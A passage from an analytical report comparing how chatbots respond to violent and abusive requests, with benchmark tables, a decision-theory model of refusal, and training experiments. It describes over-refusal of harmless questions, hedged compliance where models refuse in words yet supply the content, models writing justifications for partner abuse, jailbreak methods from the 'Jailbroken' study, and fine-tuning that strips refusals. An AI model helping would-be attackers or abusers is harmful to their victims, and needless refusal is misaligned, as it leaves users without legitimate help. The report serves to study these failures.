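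That second condition is very demanding. Suppose a model gives a complete answer to one mass-casualty request in 200, and the benchmark contains 200 such requests. Its chance of failing is 1 − (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰, or about 63%, although it withholds a complete answer 99.5% of the time. A rule like this is defensible when one good answer could contribute to many deaths, but the headline doesn't show how often a typical model helps, and a longer list of questions would produce more failures from the same models.

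The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) also reports that every model stripped of its safety training failed, and that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 points to about three without that training. Including stripped models in the sample raises the failure rate, so the rate among models as their developers released them is lower than three in five.

The 97 points for the unaltered Llama are also surprising because Meta AI, the same company's chatbot, assisted in 97% of its replies in CCDH's test. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Meta AI was very probably running a newer and larger one, so this isn't a comparison of one model with and without its app. Still, Meta came out near the top of one test and near the bottom of the other, so it's too crude to say that its models generally refuse or generally comply. A ranking of developers holds only for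 the model and the kind of question that produced it.

### When the request is openly violent

Li and colleagues took most of their 200 requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing set of harmful questions, and the rest from a public collection of real conversations. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm. GPT-5.5 classified the 3,200 replies. In a check of 100 replies, its classifications of whether the model had complied matched those of human coders on 95. Replies were coded by what they did rather than what the model said it was doing, so a reply that claimed to refuse but supplied the content counted as compliance.

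The models complied 21% of the time, fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, when it was set to write out its reasoning first.

Neither figure measures help with violence. The models withheld what the user asked for in 95% of cases involving violent crimes, but in only 47% of those involving specialised advice, which covers subjects such as medicine and law. Many people would want those questions answered. A model can therefore have a high compliance rate in this study by giving medical advice freely while refusing nearly all violent requests.

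The violent requests were mostly blunt, such as one for detailed instructions on how to injure someone. Modern models from very different companies respond to such requests in much the same way, which leaves little room for differences between developers. On average, 95% was withheld across 16 models, so one model could have complied very often only if the rest refused almost every time.

### When the request is harmful but looks like a writing task

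The models differ much more when the harm is less obvious. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six models in December 2025 by asking them to write first-person messages justifying digital abuse. The fictional scenarios involved sharing someone's intimate images, or tracking, harassing or threatening them. The 320 scenarios combined five relationships between abuser and victim, four kinds of abuse, four histories of consent and four degrees of resistance by the victim. Each scenario was worded in five ways, so every model received 1,600 requests.

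| Model | Refused | Helped with a warning | Helped without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 0.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Sampling error can't explain that gap. But the study covers only requests for persuasive writing, so the table isn't a general safety ranking. Some developers may have decided that a chatbot should write unpleasant characters, and four of the models treated the task as character writing.

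Lyu and colleagues then added a short preamble saying that a European directive on violence against women applied to the request and that supportive output would count as harmful. With the preamble, all six models refused almost every time, including Mistral Small, which had never refused without it.

The paper concludes that all the models can refuse but differ in how they classify the request by default. However, the preamble nearly gives the model the answer.

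Following a rule someone has just stated is easier than noticing unprompted that the rule applies. The result therefore shows that the models can follow the rule when it is stated, but not whether the four developers overlooked this kind of abuse or chose to allow it.

The two stricter models helped more often when the victim was a partner than when she was a stranger. ChatGPT 5.2 helped in 19.1% of cases when the victim was a long-term partner and 3.4% when she was a stranger. Claude helped 54 times, including 30 when the couple were married or living together and one when the victim was a stranger. To check that the relationship caused this, the researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in a label such as "my wife" or "a stranger". The partner label made ChatGPT 4.4 times as likely to help and Claude 10.8 times as likely. The researchers chose pairs from the areas where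 the models had failed before, so these ratios clearly show the direction of the effect but not how common the failure is.

Marriage does not justify helping someone track a spouse who has refused consent. The marital label seems to have made monitoring look like ordinary family life, much as "researcher" made weapons questions look like ordinary study. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the association from text in which couples' legitimate and abusive behaviour appear side by side.

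### Refusing in words and helping in fact

Hedged compliance made up 15% of replies in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, or more than a third of the replies that weren't outright refusals. A scoring program that checked only for apologetic openings would have counted these hedged replies as refusals, putting the refusal rate at 72% instead of 57%.

In the partner-abuse study, the models that usually refused were mostly the ones that hedged by adding a warning when they did help. Claude gave a warning in 43 of its 54 failures, and ChatGPT in 68 of its 142. The four permissive models helped 6,377 times and added a warning in 21 of those replies. Many of Claude's hedged replies called the behaviour wrong, moved on to communication and care between partners, and ended with the justification the user had asked for.

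In these replies, as in Copilot's cautious advice about rifles, the model detected the danger and still answered. Something in its training or instructions favours giving the user an answer.

The scores also depend on how warnings are counted. Lyu and colleagues didn't count them as refusals, because the user can delete the warning and send the rest. If they had, Claude's failure rate would have been 0.7% instead of 3.4%.

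### Comparisons by laboratories and governments

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the API, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated users who wanted help with plainly harmful projects, including terrorist attacks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted such requests far better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did.

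Anthropic designed those tests, and a company's models tend to do well on the kind of test its own staff have in mind. The difference between o3 and GPT-4o is harder to discount, because OpenAI offered both models at the same time, to the same customers and with the same commercial motives. A general wish to please users can't explain why one helped and the other refused.

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, runs a broader benchmark called AILuminate. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, and grades each system on a five-step scale by comparing its share of unsafe replies with that of reference models. In the first results, from December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned "very good", while GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama earned "good". Those models are long out of date, but the results show the familiar order, with Anthropic ahead of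 OpenAI.

Governments have mostly tested models for other risks. Tech Against Terrorism complains that official reviews before release concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with terrorism a secondary concern. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. Those results can't be used to predict what Kimi would tell an angry teenager about knives. GAO's covert test did cover physical attacks, using the public products.

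### Why one rate isn't enough

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest compliance rate of the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested. It was also one of three older models whose refusals mostly gave no reason and were often worded almost identically. The researchers think this could be a sign of cruder safety training. If so, its low compliance may be partly over-refusal, which a test with only harmful requests can't detect.

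A fair comparison therefore needs two rates: how often a model answers harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. Psychologists who study detection combine two such rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a hypothetical model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2, while a hypothetical model B refuses 80% and 2%, which gives about 2.9. A would score higher on a test made up only of harmful requests, but B is better at telling the two kinds apart. Under the usual assumptions behind the formula, if B's developer made it cautious enough to refuse 95% of harmful requests, it would refuse only about 11% of harmless ones.

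A developer who rewards obedience more, or who draws the line in a more permissive place, mainly changes how readily the model refuses. A model that reads context better has a higher d′, meaning it is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Both affect the refusal rate on harmful requests, so readers can't tell from that rate alone which one explains a difference between chatbots.

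Researchers have built tests of how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe questions. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless ones. Cui and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, also found that models with safety training often refuse harmless requests.

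Developers' own figures are much lower. Anthropic's safety reports give a refusal rate well under 1% on harmless requests for its 2025 Claude models. These figures don't really conflict with XSTest's, because XSTest's questions are worded to provoke mistaken refusals, unlike most harmless requests. But Anthropic wrote the questions used to produce its own figure. The best evidence for explaining the gap in refusals of violent requests would be both rates from the same outside tester, on harmless questions about weapons, schools and public figures.

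In OpenAI's half of the 2025 exchange, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. This was a drawback of their caution, but they were avoiding mistakes rather than danger, so it doesn't count as over-refusal in the sense used here.

### Why the products look so much worse

Li and colleagues found that models withheld help with violent crimes 95% of the time, while CCDH found that products refused would-be attackers 19% of the time. Both findings can be true because the testers asked very different questions.

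Other direct tests produced intermediate results. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked open-weight models for the addresses of all the synagogues in an Ohio city and the gun shops nearest to them. Either half of that request would be ordinary by itself. The models gave harmful replies in 44% of cases, though the details were often wrong. They gave harmful replies 68% of the time when asked about homemade guns and silencers.

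| Request | Tester | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Openly violent crimes | Li and colleagues | 95% |
| Explosives | Tech Against Terrorism | About 80% |
| Synagogues and nearby gun shops | ADL | At most 56% |
| Edged weapons, buying firearms | Tech Against Terrorism | About a third |
| Homemade guns and silencers | ADL | At most 32% |
| Practical questions after warning signs | CCDH | 19% |

The tests used different models and scoring rules, so their exact numbers aren't comparable. Overall, though, models clearly refuse much less often when a request resembles something an ordinary person might ask. CCDH's practical questions were of that kind, and models handle such questions badly even when reached directly instead of through an app. In CCDH's test, the evidence of intent was also in earlier messages, not in the question itself.

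Some chatbots can recognize a worrying pattern across a user's questions. Gizmodo quotes a refusal from CCDH's test in which the chatbot listed what the user had asked about (revenge on bullies, school stabbings, the map of a particular school, where to buy knives nearby) and declined because of the pattern. Benchmarks that ask only single questions don't measure this ability.

In the partner-abuse study, where the harm was explicit in the request, Claude and ChatGPT refused at nearly the same rate, 96.6% and 91.1%. In CCDH's test, carried out at about the same time, the harmful purpose appeared earlier in the conversation, and Claude refused 68% of the time while ChatGPT refused at most 39%. Much of Claude's advantage over ChatGPT may therefore come from how it handles context. This is only a plausible reading, because the tests also covered different subjects and ChatGPT's app could have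 contributed to the gap.

Gemini and DeepSeek both refused almost nothing in the partner-abuse study and helped most of the time in CCDH's. They were permissive even without the app, so the app is unlikely to have been the main cause.

Researchers could settle much of this by sending CCDH's conversations through the API, once in full and once without the opening messages. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that Digital Public Square is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. In it, AI plays the user through whole conversations, which is close to the first of those two tests. Tech Against Terrorism also plans longer exchanges for later versions of its test.

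## How helpfulness, engagement and safety goals trade off in theory

A chatbot that gives a would-be attacker a school map may have missed the warning signs, or its developer may have trained it to accept that much risk. Decision theory shows how these causes differ and why a tester who sees only the reply usually can't tell them apart.

### When refusing is worth it

Suppose a user asks for the map of a school. Let p be the chance that the user means harm, B the value of helping a harmless user, and H the cost of helping a harmful one. Let E be an engagement bonus, meaning whatever extra the company gains from any answer because a user who gets one is more likely to stay. If a refusal counts as zero, the expected value of answering is (1 − p)B − pH + E. Answering pays when that is above zero, which happens when:

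p < (B + E) / (B + H)

Only the ratios matter, so take B as 1. An H of 20 then means that helping one attacker does as much damage as helping 20 ordinary people does good. All the values in this table are invented:

| System | H | E | Refuses when p is above | At p = 7% | At p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 4.8% | Refuses | Answers |
| Engagement bonus | 20 | 1 | 9.5% | Answers | Answers |
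| Underrated harm | 9 | 0 | 10% | Answers | Answers |

Suppose the user's earlier messages indicate a 7% chance of harm. The baseline system refuses, while the system with the engagement bonus and the one that underrates harm both answer. If the baseline system overlooks those messages and estimates the chance at 1%, it answers too, though its developer's priorities haven't changed. So chatbots from a company that prioritizes engagement, one that underestimates the danger and one whose model reads context badly can all provide the same map, and a tester would score them identically.

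E could also come from compliance training rather than a wish for attention. If raters simply like getting an answer, this training would add the same bonus, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Follow-up tests can separate some of these causes. If the tester puts the warning signs in the same message as the request, a system that had overlooked them should start refusing, while the others keep answering. Distinguishing an engagement bonus from underrated harm is harder. Suppose the request is ten times as dangerous, with a true H of 200, and the system that underrates harm still counts only 45% of it. Its threshold is 1.1% and that of the system with the bonus is 1.0%, so the two still behave alike.

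The two systems differ on requests that are of little use to anyone. With B at 0.1 and H back at 20, the system that underrates harm refuses above 1.1%, while the one with the bonus refuses only above 5.5%. A chatbot that takes significant risks to answer questions of little use has probably learned to value answering for its own sake. CCDH's scripts can't test for this, because its testers didn't vary how useful the requests would be to harmless people.

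Cybersecurity researchers have tried to turn similar quantities into refusal rules. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests on five properties, including the risk of an attack, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to ask. These three roughly correspond to H, B and 1 − p. The experts who labelled the requests deliberately ignored what users said about their intentions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues instead that whether to refuse a grey-zone request depends on who is asking and why, so a safety system needs real-world context that users can't easily fake.

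The case for using context is stronger in CCDH's conversations. A school map is the same whoever asks for it, so a model that judges content alone must give it to everyone or to no one. Some people falsely claim harmless purposes, but people have little reason to invent violent ones, so a model can take a stated wish for revenge more seriously than a claim to be a researcher.

A developer can also allow replies between a full answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The older method taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, so the response could depend on how a question was worded. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered a technical question about fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. Safe-completion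 training focuses on the safety of the reply instead, and lets the model give a general overview where the details would be dangerous.

Suppose such an overview gives a harmless user half the benefit and a harmful user a tenth of the help. With B at 1, H at 20 and no bonus, a full answer is best when p is below 2.7%, an overview is best between 2.7% and 20%, and refusal is best above 20%. Overviews suit questions about chemistry or computer security. They are less useful when the request is for a map or the address of a gun shop, which has no harmless part that can be given separately. OpenAI's policy also calls for a refusal once the user has expressed a clear intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, so the model still has to detect intent.

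### How training sets the odds

The threshold gives a yes or a no, but a trained model has only a probability of refusing, which reward training changes.

Developers usually adjust the model to earn higher rewards, but subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model might learn strange replies that exploit flaws in the scoring. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal result, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists used the same exponential form long before AI researchers largely rediscovered it.

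For a choice between refusing and answering, the formula reduces to:

log-odds of refusing after training = log-odds before + (reward for refusing − reward for answering) / β

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of answering, so they are zero when the two are equally likely. If a model starts at zero, β is 1 and refusing earns 2 more than answering, the log-odds rise to 2 and the model refuses 88% of the time. Adding a reward of 1 for answering cuts the gap to 1 and refusals to 73%. The model then answers 27% of the time instead of 12%, although the developer hasn't changed the safety reward.

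The result also depends on how often the model already refused. If earlier helpfulness training had left it refusing 5% of the time, the same gap of 2 would raise that rate to only 28%.

A competing reward reduces refusals most when the model is undecided. A reward of 1 for answering lowers a 99% refusal rate to 97%, but lowers a 50% rate to 27%. This would fit the direct tests, in which models refused less often as requests looked more ordinary, though models that read context poorly would produce the same pattern.

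In the threshold example, at p = 7%, the baseline system loses 0.47 by answering, while the one with the engagement bonus gains 0.53. If we use these values as rewards in the same formula, with even starting odds and β = 1, the models would refuse 62% and 37% of the time, respectively. So a developer whose priorities favour refusing can still end up with a model that often answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this mathematics to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth. They show that training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs when agreeable replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. They trace this over-representation to existing bias in the people who compare the answers, and stronger training amplifies that bias.

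Their work also shows that the log-odds formula simplifies by assuming that all refusals are equally good and all answers are equally good. Real scores vary within each group. Under strong training, rare answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest, so a model could become more likely to answer even if the average refusal scores better than the average answer.

Helpfulness can outweigh safety when their rewards are added together. In safe-completion training, OpenAI instead multiplies a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reply follows the safety policy by a score for how helpful it is. A seriously unsafe reply scores 0 for safety, so its total reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward if it explains the reason for refusing and suggests alternatives.

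Multiplying the scores can still reward borderline replies. A very helpful reply that half breaks the rules might score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which beats a curt refusal at 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 but loses to a constructive refusal at 0.6. The method also depends on an accurate safety score. If the scorer finds nothing wrong with a school map, the map gets full marks.

Developers can also use a narrower reward for answering. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that adds a bonus, weighted at 0.4, when a model engages with a request instead of refusing it needlessly. "Engagement" here means attempting the task, not retaining users. A refusal also earns the bonus if the model's stated rule reasonably requires it for that request. In principle, the bonus discourages only needless refusals, provided that the judge can identify them.

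### Competing objectives and failed generalisation

Much of the discussion of why safety training fails goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* proposes two causes, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests make those goals conflict. The rival reward in the log-odds example is a simple case.

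They called the other cause mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous variety of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of requests. It can therefore understand and answer kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse.

To test the idea, the researchers used each cause to design ways around the safeguards, then tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their methods worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the companies' own safety testing. One method used instructions that made refusing harder. To check that the proposed mechanism was responsible, the researchers reversed those instructions, and the method then failed on every request.

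Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not solve either problem. The conflict between goals comes from what developers train the model to do, and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

The models they tested are long out of date, but later work mostly supports the distinction. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attack methods a model resisted individually could succeed when combined, as we would expect if safety training had failed to generalise. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that training on long written-out reasoning broadly improved models' abilities but weakened their safety.

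*Jailbroken* attributes failed generalisation to the narrow range of safety training, but that may be only part of the explanation. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to imitate either a safe teacher or an unsafe one, in tasks that included steering a quadcopter and managing customer records. The models imitated both teachers about equally well during training, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. If this also applies to chatbots, giving safety training its fair share of examples may not be enough to make safe behaviour generalise.

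Safety training can generalise too far as well as too little. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) gives the example of a model that refused an ordinary maths problem after such training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) may help explain this. In its experiments, strengthening one pattern in a model's internal activity made the model refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Refusal in the models tested seems to depend partly on this pattern, so a model may refuse a harmless request that happens to activate it.

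Competing objectives have also appeared in reasoning models, which developers train by rewarding correct solutions. *MortalMATH* (2026) tested what such models do when someone asks for help with a maths problem while describing an emergency. The reasoning models failed to react to the emergency, while a Llama model stopped working on the maths. The paper's hypothesis is that training almost never rewards a model for *not* solving a problem it can solve. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone having wanted more engagement.

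Wei and colleagues studied deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, whereas CCDH's testers asked without trying to defeat them. The same two failures could still explain CCDH's results. Hedged compliance might result from competing objectives, with one goal producing the warning and another the content. Safety training may also have rarely included conversations in which a user talks of revenge and, several messages later, asks a polite question about a building.

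### Who bears the harm

So far H has stood for all the harm, whoever suffers it, but the chatbot's maker will bear only part of that harm. Most victims of an attack have never dealt with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

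A company that bears 45% of an H of 20 applies the threshold rule as if H were 9. The system in the table that "underrates" the harm might therefore belong to a company that knows the danger but doesn't expect to bear most of the harm.

But the company doesn't collect all the benefit either. If it received 45% of B and bore 45% of H, its threshold would still be 4.8%. Harm to outsiders makes a company too willing to answer only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. That is plausible for violence, because subscriptions and advertising bring in money every day, while an attack is rare and its link to a chatbot is hard to prove.

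Courts could make the company bear more of the harm. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble ones Meta had recently settled. Holding a company liable is harder when a customer's misuse harms third parties, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that liability should be the main way to govern how companies develop advanced AI. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Insurers might press AI companies to take more care, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that their influence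 can extend only as far as the companies' liability.

Business customers are another source of pressure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot for customer service. When the chatbot misbehaves, the agency bears the loss. Having fewer such failures can give an agency an advantage over its rivals, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little because the agencies' fees don't cover the full value of its safety work.

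The model covers everyday failures, such as toxic replies and bad advice, but excludes catastrophic risks and victims who are neither buyers nor sellers. It therefore supports the idea that business customers will pay to avoid embarrassment, but is much less informative about whether they will pay to protect strangers.

Anthropic is more exposed to this pressure than most. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that model failures could damage those customers' trust and that safety is central to the company's brand. This fits Claude's strong record on refusals. But Microsoft also depends heavily on business customers, and Copilot helped CCDH's testers more often than Claude did. Business customers can also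 create the opposite pressure. Axios quotes a chief executive who calls the risk that they will switch to cheaper models "existential".

### Does engagement always favour answering?

The engagement bonus in the threshold rule rests on the assumption that refusals drive users away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tested this using logs of real conversations with 15 models. Because models reply partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the request's content and risk.

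Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev adjusted for differences in their requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest reduction was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. Refusals by GPT-4o reduced the chance by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

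These figures give a rough idea of how large E might be. If one more message were worth as much to the company as helping a harmless user, the largest loss would make E about 0.17 and raise the baseline threshold from 4.8% to 5.6%. For E to reach 1, as in the table, one more message would have to be worth nearly six times as much as helping a harmless user. It might be worth that much if users who leave the conversation also leave the product for good. Kireyev didn't measure whether they do, and the conversations came from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers.

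Refusals may even lead users to send more messages. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated effect was an increase, though it was too uncertain to rule out zero. In those conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would record these repeated attempts as a success.

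Users' annoyance at refusals can affect training more directly through their votes. Kireyev cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% otherwise. A developer who trained a reward model on such votes without correcting for users' dislike of refusals would add a reward for answering that competes with safety goals, even if nobody at the company was thinking about engagement.

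Research on social media suggests one reason an attention-seeking company might be stricter. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) use a theoretical model to show that a platform can increase its profits by removing extreme posts, because the moderate users it gains outnumber the extreme users it loses. In the model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but is less strict when it does. This effect depends on users seeing each other's posts, whereas a chatbot's reply stays private unless someone publishes it. A chatbot company would therefore have to attract cautious users through its reputation, for instance among parents who have read about a test like CCDH's.

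Snapchat and Meta both live mainly on advertising, yet their chatbots came out near opposite ends of that test.

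## Training experiments on helpfulness and safety

Researchers can test the effect of compliance training more directly than they can test a company's motives. They take copies of one model, train each copy on a different mixture of examples and count how often each one refuses. If the copies behave differently, the examples must be the reason.

The experiments support part of Ahmed's claim. A model trained only to be helpful also helps with harmful requests. But training on a few hundred safety examples can reverse most of this effect, at least for blunt requests.

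### Training for both goals at once

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic were, as far as they knew, the first to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness explicitly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they paid people to chat with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more* harmful one, so that the researchers could treat the other as better. The workers made about 118,000 choices for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness.

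The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind of choice did much worse than chance on the other kind. Guessing would have got half of the choices right, so the training had taught the model to score the wrong replies higher. For example, a model that rewards only helpfulness would score a reply that gives a bank robber a plan above one that doesn't. Chatbots trained on helpfulness alone were also far easier to lead into harmful replies than chatbots trained on both.

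The conflict was milder in larger models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

Safety training could also go too far. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Models could score very well on harmlessness with replies like "I can't answer that", which are much easier to learn than useful answers. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts.

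Anthropic's researchers had wanted a model that would go beyond refusing, by explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. They called this a "hostage negotiator", and it is close to what CCDH later counted as discouragement. Their data couldn't teach this behavior, because workers had always picked the worse reply and so never showed the model what an excellent one looked like. Claude's discouragement rate of 76% in CCDH's test is consistent with the researchers' goal, but nobody outside Anthropic can establish whether that goal led to the result.

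Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how much safety data a model needs. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary requests and answers. Without safety examples, a small Llama model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious requests. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or roughly 2% to 5% of the mixture, made its answers substantially less harmful and left its general abilities almost unchanged. With 2,000, it wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

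The wording of the examples also mattered. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions ("How do I...?") were more likely to comply when the same kind of request came as an instruction ("Write a guide to..."). This is a small case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

Bianchi and colleagues also tested Guanaco, a model whose training data seemed to include some safety examples by accident. It gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 50 malicious requests. In many of these answers, it warned that something might be illegal and then suggested ways to do it anyway. This hedged compliance suggests that a few accidental safety examples can teach a model to add a warning without teaching it to withhold the content.

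### More safety data or better safety data

Later experiments have found much the same trade-off. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training on safety examples enabled two models to resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but their refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose above 20%. The proposed cause is that a model represents "kill weeds" and "kill a neighbour" in similar ways, so training it to refuse one also pushes it towards refusing the other.

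*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) shows that the proportions of training data matter as well as the totals. When the developers of this small Brazilian Portuguese model added many refusal examples but no ordinary ones, ordinary data fell from about 49% of the mixture to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the balance fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of that situation. The comparisons used only 34 harmless requests, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

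*DataRx* (2026) reports that raising the share of safety data in training usually reduced harmful answers but made models refuse more harmless requests. With one widely used dataset, however, raising the share made models less safe. The likely reasons are poor-quality examples and narrow coverage, which can teach a model to recognise only a few familiar dangers.

The content of the safety examples may matter most of all. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical safety replies into the stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for refusing. They trained copies of the same models on the apology, the reason or both, using 256 safety examples alongside 1,024 ordinary ones. A Llama model trained on both parts answered 39% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest. The copy trained on reasons alone answered 71% and still complied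 with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. When the reasons named the specific act, it answered 80% of the harmless questions.

Adding more examples widened the difference. Trained on 2,048 apologies instead of 256, the Llama model answered 16% of the harmless questions, down from 48%. The copy trained on reasons barely changed. Kim and Kim conclude that training on stock refusals makes models react to alarming words, and cite a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

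Even with the better training examples, the models complied with some harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, the source of most of Li and colleagues' harmful requests, the Llama model trained on reasons complied 29% of the time and a Mistral model 19%.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Companies often train a finished model further, for example to tutor pupils or to answer questions about their products. In several experiments, this further training made models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new examples contained nothing harmful.

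Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests and answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests of 11 kinds. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models, training them on only 100 ordinary examples.

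| Model | Harmless data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca, 100 examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly, 100 examples | 6.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca, 100 examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |
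| Qwen2.5 7B | Dolly, 100 examples | 7.3% | 73.6% |

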